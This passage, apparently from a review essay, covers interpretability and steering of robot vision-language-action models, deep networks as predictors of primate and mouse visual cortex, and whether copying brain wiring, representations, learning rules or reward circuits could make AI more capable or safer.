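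The named features are also useful for monitoring. In π₀.₅, they distinguished failing runs from successful ones about as well as the full activity did, with half as many false alarms. If the feature for closing the gripper is active but the feature for being near the bowl is not, the monitor can report that the gripper is closing too early.

Lesions have been less informative. Jin and colleagues silenced individual features whose activity changed at events such as grasps. In OpenVLA, this lowered average success from 68% to 49%, while silencing random features had no such effect. In the action module of π₀.₅, silencing any one of the most active features usually reduced success from 96% to almost zero. If every movement depends on a feature, silencing it reveals little about what the feature does, as with the transistors that every game needed on the 6502 chip. When the researchers weakened,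 rather than silenced, features chosen for an event in one task, success fell by 24 percentage points on that task and by 27 on a different one.

### The instruction and the scene

A model may complete a task without using the instruction. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave π₀.₅ no instruction, and it still completed 57% of runs on LIBERO's long tasks, compared with 86% normally. On another set, where the scene did not show which of several tasks to do, removing the instruction reduced its success from 93% to 6%. When they told it not to do a task, it still did the task in 97% of 30 runs. Yet a probe could identify the type of instruction from the model's activity with over 99% accuracy.

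In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked the routes by which words can affect actions in π₀.₅. The action module can read the instruction's tokens directly or read image tokens that have already exchanged information with them. With no routes blocked, the success rate on the long tasks was 93.5%.

| Route blocked | Success |
|---|---|
| Action module reading the words | 39.0% |
| Exchange between words and image | 0.0% |
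| Both | 71.5% |
| Action module reading the image | 0.0% |

The model did well when both of the words' routes were blocked, presumably because the scene was enough to identify most of the tasks. Testing only the exchange between words and image would suggest that the model cannot work without it, but blocking one route alone probably left the action module with a combination of signals that never occurs in normal use. The routes also differ between models. In OpenVLA, blocking the words while the model generated its actions reduced success to zero on every set of tasks.

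An and Ha studied a case in which the scene did not determine which cube the robot should move next. They trained GR00T to put red, green and blue cubes into a box in five of the six possible orders, then asked for the sixth, red-green-blue. In training, whenever the red cube went in first, the blue cube went in second. The model succeeded in 65% of runs, and in 20% it put the blue cube in second.

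An and Ha examined 19 moments just after the red cube went in, using a version of the model from earlier in training. A probe of the vision-language part correctly gave green as the next target in all 19, although seven of those runs failed. The probe was somewhat biased towards green, since it was right only 14 times out of 19 when the instruction called for blue. Changing the instruction from green to blue altered the action module's activity less in the failed runs than in the successful ones. An and Ha could not identify where this difference began, but they raised the success rate to 81% with a training method that looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly.

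### How much of the path researchers have traced

The most complete accounts so far describe large modules. Grant and colleagues argue that the vision-language part selects the goal and the action module generates the movement. They ran five models without an instruction and edited the activity at the positions where the instruction would have been. In four of the five, this restored the right goal, but edits taken from the wrong task did not.

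They also argue that the action module stores movements to fixed coordinates. When they recorded the module's activity in π₀.₅ during one task and inserted it during another, the arm followed the first task's movements 99.6% of the time. On a real UR10e arm, they recorded the activity, moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, and then inserted the recording. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

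This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Grant and colleagues inserted the activity into the last two of the module's 18 layers, at every action position. The last layer's activity almost completely determines the output, so the arm would have repeated the recorded movement regardless of how the earlier layers had produced it. Without the insertion, the real arm went to the object's new position. Better evidence that these models depend on familiar positions comes from a benchmark they cite, in which slightly moving the objects reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero and π₀.₅'s to at most 38%.

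None of these studies follows a signal feature by feature from the image to the arm, and Shi and colleagues leave causal circuits to future work. The fly researchers could at least name candidate neurons at each stage between sensing sugar and moving the muscle. Some of the tools for doing the same in a robot model have been built separately, for other kinds of models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to models that answer in text about images, though people still have to work out the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to image generators, which refine noise much as an action module does. Each of its graphs explains one feature at one position and one refinement step, so GR00T's 16 actions and four refinement steps would need at least 64 graphs for a single cycle.

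### Whether steering shows understanding

The best argument that it does comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who named the concepts before testing them. The arm moved in the way the name described for 12 of 14 concepts, which would be unlikely if the names were arbitrary. Swann's hovering arm also fits what the researchers had inferred from recordings.

But steering can work just as well when nobody knows what a feature represents. Jin and colleagues picked a feature at random in the action module of π₀.₅ and amplified it by half. The arm lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher than usual and still completed the task in all 30 trials. They write that the meaning of individual features remains unclear and that choosing a feature for a desired change is an open problem.

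Even a sensible name for a group of units may be wrong. Häon and colleagues warn that a "slow" group could mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Both would slow the arm, so measuring its speed cannot distinguish them. If the units represent care, the arm should still finish an unfamiliar task but take longer. If they make the arm stick, it should fail more often as the push gets stronger. The units might instead reproduce the slow demonstrations from training, and then they should have little effect on a task that people had demonstrated at only one speed.

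Better control can make such mistakes harder to notice. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats steering as a feedback problem and reports success rates of 74% when steering height and 76% when steering speed. Feedback can compensate for a direction that does something other than its name suggests, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm whether or not its designer knows how the heater works.

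Fixing a feature's value also overrides whatever normally activates it. The experiment can show that a "down" feature lowers the arm, but not how the image of a bowl activates that feature.

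## The visual cortex and the networks that predict it

When a monkey looks at a bowl, signals from its eyes pass through a series of brain areas called the ventral stream. The main ones are V1, V2, V4 and finally the inferotemporal cortex, or IT. Many V1 neurons respond to edges, and physiologists can describe their responses with simple formulas. The activity of IT neurons identifies an object even when its position, size and angle change, but nobody has found comparable formulas for these neurons. Artificial networks predict IT responses better than any earlier kind of model, and the first to do so had been built to recognise objects, not to imitate neurons. Many neuroscientists take this as the main evidence that brains and trained networks arrive at similar representations.

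### Networks built to recognise objects

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at thousands of images of animals, cars, faces and other objects, shown from many angles against unrelated backgrounds. They ran the same images through thousands of convolutional networks, in which each layer applies the same small filters at every position. They drew the filters' weights at random and varied 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the units' thresholds.

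They measured how well a simple classifier could name the objects from each network's output, and how well that output predicted the responses of neurons in IT. Networks that were better at one were usually better at the other. The correlation was 0.55 when the networks' settings were random and 0.78 when a search had chosen them for recognition. The networks that were best at recognition predicted the responses as well as networks selected for predicting them.

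The team then searched for a larger network that was good at recognition, using pictures of entirely different objects. The network they found had four layers and identified the test objects as accurately as a classifier using the IT recordings. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at a typical IT site, almost twice as much as the best of the earlier models, which included HMAX, a model designed to explain the higher visual areas. The new network's third layer was its best predictor of V4, at 51.7%, compared with 34.1% for the best alternative.

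The network had more in common with IT and V4 than the ability to sort objects. Yamins and colleagues tested a hypothetical model that was given every object's category. It predicted IT less well than the network did, and explained almost nothing in V4.

### How to score a prediction

Researchers usually score a network's predictions by linear regression. For each neuron, they find the weighted sum of the network's units that best matches the neuron's responses to some of the images. They then use the same weights to predict the neuron's responses to images they held back.

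Suppose a network has two units, and a neuron's responses to the first set of images fit the formula

predicted rate = 20 × unit 1 + 10 × unit 2

The table shows what happens with four images held back from the fitting.

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Predicted rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 40 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 40 | 30 |

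The predicted and measured rates have a correlation of 0.6. Squaring this gives 0.36, so the network explains 36% of the variance. But a neuron responds differently each time the same image is shown, and no model given only the image can predict those fluctuations. If repeated showings indicate that the images account for 72% of the variance, the noise ceiling is 72%. The network's score is then 0.36 ÷ 0.72, or 50% of the explainable variance. Some studies report the correlation without squaring it, which gives higher numbers for the same fit.

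The regression makes a high score much easier to reach. The 2014 network had 1,250 top-level outputs, and the researchers fitted a new set of weights to them for each neuron. A high score means the network contains the information needed to predict the neuron, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. No single unit has to behave like the neuron, and the network may have computed the information differently from the brain.

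### Different networks, similar scores

Brain-Score, a public benchmark launched in 2018, made such comparisons routine. Anyone can submit a network, and the site ranks it by how well it predicts recordings and behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes the test for V4 and IT. The test fits a regression to the responses to 90% of 2,560 images, predicts the responses to the other 10%, and repeats this ten times.

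In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine very different networks with brain scans of people looking at 62 objects. After training and fitting, all nine predicted the brain responses well, with about equal scores.

Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions to find out whether larger networks and more training would help. Averaged over the visual areas, the neural score followed the curve

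score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

where C is the computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. Raising C from a million to 100 million lifts the score from 0.42 to 0.45, and no amount of computing would lift it above 0.48. A separate score, for how closely the networks' confusions between objects matched those of primates, showed no such limit.

In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) extended the comparison to eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. Neural scores levelled off in all of them. Design mattered when networks had little training, and a recurrent network modelled on the ventral stream did especially well, but other designs caught up with more training and some overtook it. Training one network further on neural recordings raised its average score only from 0.529 to 0.535. Using more recordings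 to fit the regression had the largest effect of anything they tried, so a network's score can rise substantially without any change to the network.

The convergence fits two interpretations. Brains and well-trained networks may all be approaching one good way to represent natural images, or the score may be too coarse to separate networks that work differently. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) give some support to the second interpretation in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*. The match between successive layers and successive brain areas had been one of the most striking parts of the evidence, but they found that a network trained directly on scans of human V1 to V4 could predict these areas without arranging its representations in that order. Even internal recordings therefore do not remove the non-uniqueness here.

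### Better recognition without better prediction

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found that the upper limit on how well modern networks predict IT fell as the networks got better at recognising objects. We would expect the opposite if recognising objects makes a network resemble IT. They tested 135 networks on recordings that showed which parts of an image excited neurons in IT. One network that identified 74.3% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard recognition test, predicted the neurons as well as a much larger one that identified 84.9%.

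Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, place the turning point on Brain-Score at around 70% accuracy on ImageNet. They suggest that the more accurate networks rely on different visual features than people do. They used a game in which players marked the parts of a picture that identify the object, and compared those parts with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. Above a certain accuracy, more accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

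The team also changed how they trained networks, by lowering

recognition error + λ × difference between the network's map and the human map

where λ sets how much the human maps count. The six networks they trained this way in 2023 predicted the neurons significantly better than the best of the others. The architectures were ordinary ones, so much of the mismatch must come from the training, not the design.

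It is less certain whether better recognition makes prediction worse. The 2023 experiment used only 14 images for each of two monkeys, and fewer than 100 neurons, all in regions selected for their response to faces. Gokce and colleagues used far more data and found that prediction scores levelled off, with more accurate networks still scoring slightly higher on average. They also checked some large networks from the public collection that Linsley's team used, and those scores levelled off too. The decline may therefore be specific to certain recordings from IT. Both groups agree that better recognition no longer does much to improve predictions of the brain.

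### A model trained on mouse neurons

Researchers can also skip object recognition and train a network on neural activity from the start. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. Their network has four parts:

- One part uses the mouse's eye movements to work out what it can see of the screen.
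- Another represents the mouse's state, based on its running and the size of its pupils.
- A large recurrent core combines these two signals.
- A readout converts the core's activity into a prediction for each neuron, using a weighted sum at one location in the image.

They trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, then froze it and fitted only the other three parts for each new mouse. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the median correlation between the network's predictions and the neurons' responses to new videos passed 0.65, after correcting for noise. Networks trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour of data to do as well.

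Predicting responses to new kinds of stimuli was a harder test. The training videos showed natural scenes, but the model also predicted responses to still photographs, drifting stripes, flashing dots, moving noise and clouds of moving dots. With 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching natural video, the model could predict responses to drifting stripes with a median correlation above 0.55. The researchers also used the model to estimate each neuron's preferred orientation. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the estimate was typically within 4 degrees of the angle measured in the mouse.

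The model also contained some information about anatomy. Each neuron has 512 readout weights, which describe what it responds to. A classifier given only these weights identified a neuron's anatomical cell type, out of 11 types, 32% of the time, compared with 9% by guessing. Part of this accuracy could reflect the depth of the cells, because imaging quality changes with depth. But adding the weights to a classifier that already used depth still improved its accuracy.

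This is one of the strongest results for any brain area on the first test of an explanation, prediction on new inputs. It also weakens the 2014 argument that a match with the brain points to the task the brain evolved to do, because the researchers trained this network only to predict neurons. But all the new inputs were shown on a screen. The researchers also did not silence neurons in a mouse and compare the effects with a matching change to the model, so the model's success does not show that its core works as the cortex does.

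### What a good score can hide

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that neuroscientists are wrong to infer from good predictions that a network and the brain share a mechanism. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work differently. They recommend testing for a shared mechanism with controlled experiments that change one property of an image at a time.

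Such experiments separate properties that usually occur together. Suppose a neuron responds to round objects and a network unit to smooth ones, and in 90% of photographs the object is either both or neither. If each property occurs in half the photographs, the two responses have a correlation of 0.8, and the unit explains 64% of the neuron's variance, more than the 2014 network did. A smooth cube or a rough ball would reveal the difference, but a benchmark that averages over ordinary photographs contains few of them.

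Real networks make substitutions of this kind. In one experiment that Bowers and colleagues describe, researchers added a single pixel to each training photograph and set its position by the object's category. The networks learned to classify by the pixel and ignored the object. In another, networks that relied on small patches of pixels matched IT as closely, by representational similarity analysis, as networks trained on natural photographs did. This happened only when the researchers had positioned the patches to fit the representational distances in IT, so the result does not show that ordinary networks achieve their scores this way.

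Behaviour provides more direct evidence. When a picture shows a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin, people usually call it a cat, while many networks classify it as an elephant. Researchers have also compared people's and networks' mistakes image by image, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For pictures reduced to their edges, the ten networks then at the top of Brain-Score reached only 0.17. Their rankings had little to do with this agreement, because the benchmark combined many kinds of image into an overall score. Brain-Score's data for IT also came from just three monkeys at the time.

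These results refute the claim that a high score makes a network a good model of human vision. They do not explain why object recognition helped so much in 2014, or why a network can predict a mouse's response to patterns it has never received. A digital clock predicts another clock because engineers built both to follow the same time. Similarly, a network might predict a cortex because both must solve the same problem under the same constraints, which would still be worth knowing.

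### Judging a research programme

The article drew many replies. Schrimpf and other researchers objected that it disputed the leading models without producing better ones, and that it avoided the public benchmarks. Bowers and colleagues had already answered part of this objection by pointing out that psychologists have older models that explain many experiments on how people recognise shapes, but the benchmarks exclude these models because they cannot take a photograph as input. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended networks as a general framework in which psychologists can study both individual findings and the whole range of human cognition.

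*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) makes a broader defence, based on the work of the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that scientists work within programmes, each with a core of assumptions they protect and a belt of more specific hypotheses they test. For example, when planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. Lakatos thought a programme deserves support while it keeps producing new predictions, some of which succeed. The core of the neuroconnectionist programme is that artificial networks are a good language for theories of the brain, and its belt contains claims about particular designs, training data and learning rules.

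On this view, researchers can use a network's failures to design the next model. For example, tiny changes to an image can make a network misname an object that people still recognise. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the network lacks some mechanism for robust vision, which researchers should then look for. The networks trained with human attention maps are a good example of this approach. Linsley's group found a specific failure, proposed a cause, changed the training and better predicted neurons that had played no part in the training. Linsley and Serre (2023) agreed in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, their commentary on Bowers, that networks use the wrong strategies and that the problem was getting worse, but they argued that better training could fix it.

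The weakness of this defence is that its core is almost impossible to refute. A large enough network can imitate nearly any relation between images and responses, so defenders can always try another design or set of training data. The plateau in neural scores is strong evidence against one hypothesis in the belt, that engineers will produce better models of the brain simply by improving object recognition. For the other hypotheses, defenders need to say in advance which experiments a successful model must reproduce. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, point out that researchers often do not know this. For instance, it is unclear whether a model of vision should see the same illusions as people.

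### Prediction at the expense of understanding

Even a network that reproduced the results of every experiment might not help anyone understand the visual cortex. Chirimuuta describes three generations of models of visual neurons and argues that the models have become better at prediction but harder to understand.

The earliest are linear models that simply add and subtract the light from different regions. They work for spots and bars but fail on natural images. The next generation allows for interactions between neurons. In the normalisation model, for example, a neuron's response is

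d² / (c² + sum of d² over a group of neurons)

where d is how strongly the image drives each neuron and c is a constant. If d is 4, c is 2 and the sum is 28, the response is 16/32, or 0.5. A second pattern that drives only the neighbours might raise the sum to 60, and the response would fall to 0.25. Anyone can see from the formula that adding patterns will weaken the response. But these models also predicted natural images poorly.

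The third generation of models, convolutional networks, predicted responses much better. One learned the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of film, and a version trained only on random flicker still predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well. Yet nobody could write down the function the network had learned in a form people could study. Chirimuuta argues that such a network predicts what a neuron will do but doesn't explain why the neuron uses one code rather than another. With the earlier models, scientists could relate the formula to a principle, such as transmitting information efficiently.

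Chirimuuta does not present this as a law, and later mathematics might recover a usable formula from a network. There are signs that this is happening for the early stages of vision. Linsley and colleagues report that researchers who examined the units of networks fitted to the salamander's retina found explanations of how it anticipates motion. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reduces the networks for V1 in mice and monkeys to small two-layer models. The gap between prediction and understanding may have been temporary for the retina and V1.

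### One opaque system in place of another

Critics say that using networks in neuroscience is "replacing one black box with another". Thompson replies in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that whether something is a black box depends on what one wants to know.

Network models make it easier to find out what a visual area responds to. Physiologists have to show the area the right stimulus, but as *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* explains, they cannot know which stimulus is right until they know what the area responds to. With a model, they can test far more images than an animal could watch, pick the few that should excite a neuron most, and show those to the animal. They can also keep using the model after the animal is dead. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons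 in one mouse and then sliced the tissue to map its wiring. They can still test new stimuli on the model of those neurons and relate the results to the map.

Silencing a unit in a model shows what that unit does in the model, but the finding applies to the brain only if the brain has a counterpart to that unit. When many designs predict the same neurons about equally well, a mechanism found in one may be absent from the others. Researchers could narrow the choice of models by searching for images for which the best models make different predictions and showing those images to an animal.

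Studying a network in place of the cortex therefore helps show what a neuron responds to. It helps much less in explaining how the neuron comes to respond that way, because the network has millions of weights and itself needs a simpler explanation. Linsley and colleagues used one of their specially trained networks to predict which parts of an image drive neurons in IT, and physiologists can test those predictions. But the predictions don't explain how earlier areas combine their signals to detect those parts.

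## What opacity does to the case for brain-like AI

Neuroscientists use trained networks to study brains, but some researchers want to go in the other direction and use brains as a model for AI. An engineer could copy a brain's wiring, the representations it has learned, its learning rules and architecture, or its reward system, which determines what an animal finds pleasant or unpleasant. The argument for doing so has four premises:

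1. Brains have abilities or safeguards that AI lacks.
2. These come from particular features of the brain.
3. People can identify those features and copy them into a machine.
4. The machine will then have the same abilities or safeguards.

Brains have abilities that engineers want. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* notes that they are flexible and need little data and energy. The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman once suggested that a new institute for brain-inspired AI limit its computers to the power of a light bulb, which is what a brain uses, but the institute declined. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, add that people cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. They also acknowledge that people wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, so the brain's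 safeguards are less dependable than its abilities.

Some of these abilities may not come from the brain alone. Mineault and colleagues note that even identical twins can lead very different lives, and some critics think intelligence requires a body and a society. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, replies in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that engineers could give a brain-like AI a virtual body or simulated hormones if it needed them.

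Opacity matters most for identifying the right features and copying them, and how much it matters depends on what engineers copy.

| What engineers copy | What they have to understand | What they can leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | how each part responds to its inputs | what the activity represents |
| Learned representations | which aspects of the activity are worth copying | how the brain produces them |
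| Learning rules and architecture | how experience changes connections, and the layout it starts from | what the system ends up learning |
| Reward system | what triggers innate rewards, and how they become attached to learned concepts | most of the learned content |

### Copying the wiring

In whole brain emulation, engineers would scan a brain and simulate it in enough detail to reproduce what it does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. In principle, a good enough emulation would keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality, even if nobody knew how the brain stored them.

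Bostrom is right that emulators could do without a theory of representations, but they would still need the correct rule for every part. A wiring diagram does not supply these rules, as the roundworm shows. Even measurement errors of less than 0.2 per cent could ruin the emulation of a steady gaze, because the feedback that holds the eyes in place must be tuned so precisely. A living brain may correct small tuning errors by learning, in which case emulators would need its learning rules too.

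Opacity makes these errors hard to find. If an emulation behaved strangely, its builders could not tell from the behaviour which constant was wrong. Normal behaviour would be weak evidence that its neurons were modelled correctly, as the virtual fly showed. The builders would have to compare activity in the emulation with activity in the original brain across many situations.

Mineault and colleagues expect detailed simulations of whole brains to be many years away and very inefficient to run. Bostrom thought a cruder technique would probably come first and produce a "distorted human-ish mind". He expected work on emulation to contribute even earlier to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing any particular brain.

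### Fitting a robot's vocabulary to a monkey's brain

Engineers can also train an AI system to have representations like those in a brain. They need brain recordings and a measure of similarity, but they don't need to know what the recorded patterns mean, so opacity doesn't prevent this kind of training.

*Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (Jadhav, 2026) tried this with Moto, a robot model that learns from video without being told what the robot is doing. Moto's tokenizer describes the change between two video frames with eight tokens, each chosen from 128 codes. A decoder then has to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and the eight chosen codes. The rest of the model uses these codes as a vocabulary for actions.

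Training rewards good reconstructions, but it does not determine which movements share a code. Jadhav trained the tokenizer twice from different random starting points, with one run longer than the other, and both versions reconstructed the frames well. But even with the best possible matching between their codes, the two versions agreed on only 4.1% of tokens, compared with 3.9% for random pairings. Running the published tokenizer with less precise arithmetic changed 74% of its codes. Jadhav took advantage of this severe non-uniqueness. If many vocabularies reconstruct frames equally well, recordings from a brain could determine which one the robot gets.

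The recordings came from the ventral premotor cortex, an area that helps prepare hand movements, while one macaque drew shapes. For each pair of shapes, Jadhav measured how different the neural responses were. He then trained the tokenizer on robot video and on pictures of the monkey's strokes, lowering

reconstruction error + 0.3 × (mismatch with the cortex + penalty for using few codes)

The mismatch concerns which shapes the system treats as similar. Suppose the tokenizer uses codes 5 and 9 for both a circle and a zigzag, but codes 20 and 31 for a straight line. If the monkey's neurons respond similarly to the circle and the line but differently to the zigzag, training makes the codes for the circle and line more similar and those for the circle and zigzag less similar.

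Jadhav kept five shapes out of this part of the training, a circle and an L in four orientations. He compared the ten distances between these shapes in each tokenizer with those in the cortex. A score of 1 means that the two sets of distances have the same order, and a score near 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

| What the tokenizer was trained to match | Score on the five new shapes |
|---|---|
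| Premotor cortex | 0.52 |
| Premotor cortex, with the shape labels shuffled | 0.41 |
| Nothing (two runs) | 0.24 and 0.26 |
| Random distances | −0.03 |
| Descriptions of the shapes in words | −0.06 |
| Movement of the pen | −0.17 |

The match with the cortex carried over to new shapes, but a much simpler description, the direction in which the pen first moved, did better. It scored 0.65 with no training. The monkey recordings end 0.2 seconds after the pen starts moving, while a typical stroke lasts 0.8 to 1 second, so they may mostly reflect how a stroke begins. If so, an engineer could have written the useful part in one line of code, without any brain recordings.

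Another reason for doubt is that the tokenizer trained on shuffled labels scored nearly as well, even though shuffling should have removed any useful information about the shapes. Jadhav points out that the control was imperfect because the shuffling let patterns from some of the five test shapes into the training. He also trained only one tokenizer for each target, so the gap of 0.11 could be chance.

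The match also had drawbacks. The tokenizer's reconstruction error was 1.76 times that of the tokenizers with no target, and on robot video it used only 44 of its 128 codes. Jadhav had not yet tested whether the new vocabulary helps a robot, but he had specified the test in advance. Over 1,000 sequences of five tasks, a robot using the premotor vocabulary must beat both robots whose vocabularies had no target, by more than those two differ from each other.

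Other attempts have shown practical benefits. Jadhav cites work in which matching a network to the visual cortex of a mouse or a monkey made the network harder to fool with small changes to an image. He also cites a 2026 study in which matching controllers to a monkey's motor cortex improved a simulated arm's reaching. But the benefit does not always depend on anything specific to a brain. Jadhav cites evidence that random targets with the statistics of neural data can also help, and that similarities between the pixels of images can be used in place of neural recordings.

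Engineers can copy representations from an opaque system, but it is hard for them to know what they have copied. Because the usual measures of similarity give more weight to strong signals, a network trained to match a brain could reproduce an easy distinction, such as the direction of a stroke, and miss a weaker signal that the brain uses for something harder.

### Copying how the brain learns

Lillicrap and Kording doubted that anyone could briefly describe what a network has learned. In 2019 they conjectured that the brain's rules of development and learning may be far easier to understand than what those rules produce. That same year, Blake Richards and a large group of neuroscientists and AI researchers similarly proposed that neuroscientists explain brain circuits by their objectives, learning rules and architectures instead of by what each neuron responds to.

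If they are right, opacity hardly affects this kind of copying. An engineer who knew how the cortex learns could build a machine that learns the same way without knowing how a brain represents a cat. Neuroscientists do not yet know the brain's learning rules, but those rules may turn out to be simple.

The main doubt is whether the starting point is also simple. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023) points out that simple developmental rules can produce repeated modules, such as those in the retina, but cannot directly encode a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's innate fear of the smell of foxes. The researchers therefore looked for ways to compress a network's weights into a much smaller "genome" that still produces a network that performs its task well from the start.

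Such compression is possible if the wiring follows a pattern. A thousand neurons have a million possible connections. But if there are 20 types of neuron and each connection depends only on the types of the two cells, a table of 400 entries and a list of 1,000 labels can replace the full list of connections. These would be enough to copy the wiring, but someone who read them might not be able to tell that it produces a fear of foxes.

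History suggests that engineers have rarely copied the brain closely. Gershman examined the best-known examples in 2024 and concluded that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. Convolutional networks, for example, go back to recordings that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made in the visual cortex around 1960. They found that cells differ in the size and shape of the regions they respond to. Convolutional networks depart from this biology by using the same filter everywhere, which proved very useful because it leaves far fewer weights to learn. A filter with 25 weights that covers 10,000 positions has only 25 weights to learn, while a separate filter for each position would require 250,000.

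Reinforcement learning is a second example. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted to explain how animals learn, and in 1981 they published a model of classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. By 1990 they had a better one, based on an algorithm that learns from the error

reward now + next prediction of reward − current prediction of reward

The data on animals had hardly changed in between, but according to Gershman, Sutton and Barto had worked out the structure of the problem. Neuroscientists later found that the activity of some dopamine neurons changes much as this error does.

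Gershman argues that nobody can tell which details of a brain matter just by looking at it, because that takes a theory of what the brain is computing. People lack such a theory for an opaque brain, which is a serious problem for the premise that they can identify the right features. He suggests using the brain as a check instead. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find signs of it in the brain, the engineers are probably on the right track.

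Even a complete copy of the brain's learning rules would not make the resulting machine easy to understand. Programmers can read every line of the code that trains today's language models, but the trained models are still opaque.

### Copying what the brain finds rewarding

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, begins with no useful knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that produce rewards, reflexes and other signals. He traces all human motives, including compassion and a sense of justice, directly or indirectly to the steering subsystem.

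A brain-like AI would have the same two parts. Its world-model would be a vast collection of unlabeled learned entries, so programmers could not find the entry for "human welfare" and mark it as good. But they could write the reward function themselves. Byrnes concludes that safety depends heavily on this code, and that the wrong code would make the machine indifferent to whether people live or die. He says nobody yet knows what the right code is.

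No gene specifies which neurons will come to represent colleagues, so it is not obvious how an innate circuit could reward something as abstract as a colleague's respect. In an Asterisk essay, Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, explains Byrnes's proposal that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each receives input from many learned neurons and learns to predict one innate signal, such as the one that triggers laughter. Inputs that help the prediction grow stronger, and the others fade.

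A simple learning rule shows how this could work. Suppose an assessor for laughter has two inputs, one active during a game and one active on Tuesdays, and both start with a weight of 0. After each event, every active input's weight changes by half the error in the prediction.

| Event | Laughter signal | Prediction | Weight of "game" afterwards | Weight of "Tuesday" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
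| A game on a Tuesday | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A Tuesday without a game | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A game on another day | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The assessor comes to rely mainly on the game, although the innate circuit contains nothing about games. An engineer could use the same method to attach rewards to concepts in a world-model that nobody can read. The opacity of the learned content should therefore matter less for copying the reward system than for copying the other three things.

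Opacity still matters because a Thought Assessor is a kind of probe, and it can learn the wrong thing. If games happened only on Tuesdays, both weights would stay at 0.5 and the assessor would predict some laughter on any Tuesday. An assessor meant to detect kindness might similarly learn to detect smiling faces. To find the mistake, engineers would have to test the machine in situations where only one of the two is present, or understand its learned concepts after all.

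*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) had already proposed that the brain optimises many cost functions, which vary between areas and over development. In his later essay, Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have explored training signals much less, so the steering circuits are where neuroscience can still help, including with alignment. In support, he notes that a large share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. He also cites circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and company rewarding, and the about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron in fruit flies that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre.

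These findings show that innate circuits shape social behaviour, but not that the cortex begins without useful knowledge. Many evolutionary psychologists think that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex, and other researchers compare evolution to pretraining. If either group is right, some of what makes people kind may be in the cortex's innate wiring, and copying the rewards would not be enough. Byrnes replies that learning cannot produce motives without a reward. The game-playing program MuZero, for example, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. That supports the need for a reward function, but a brain could have both a reward function and innate knowledge.

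Human drives can also lead to different motives in different people. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives the example of someone who is proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses. They may have learned it because popular older children admired such knowledge, or because they loved the films and that love became part of how they saw themselves. An engineer who copied both drives could not be sure which would have more influence.

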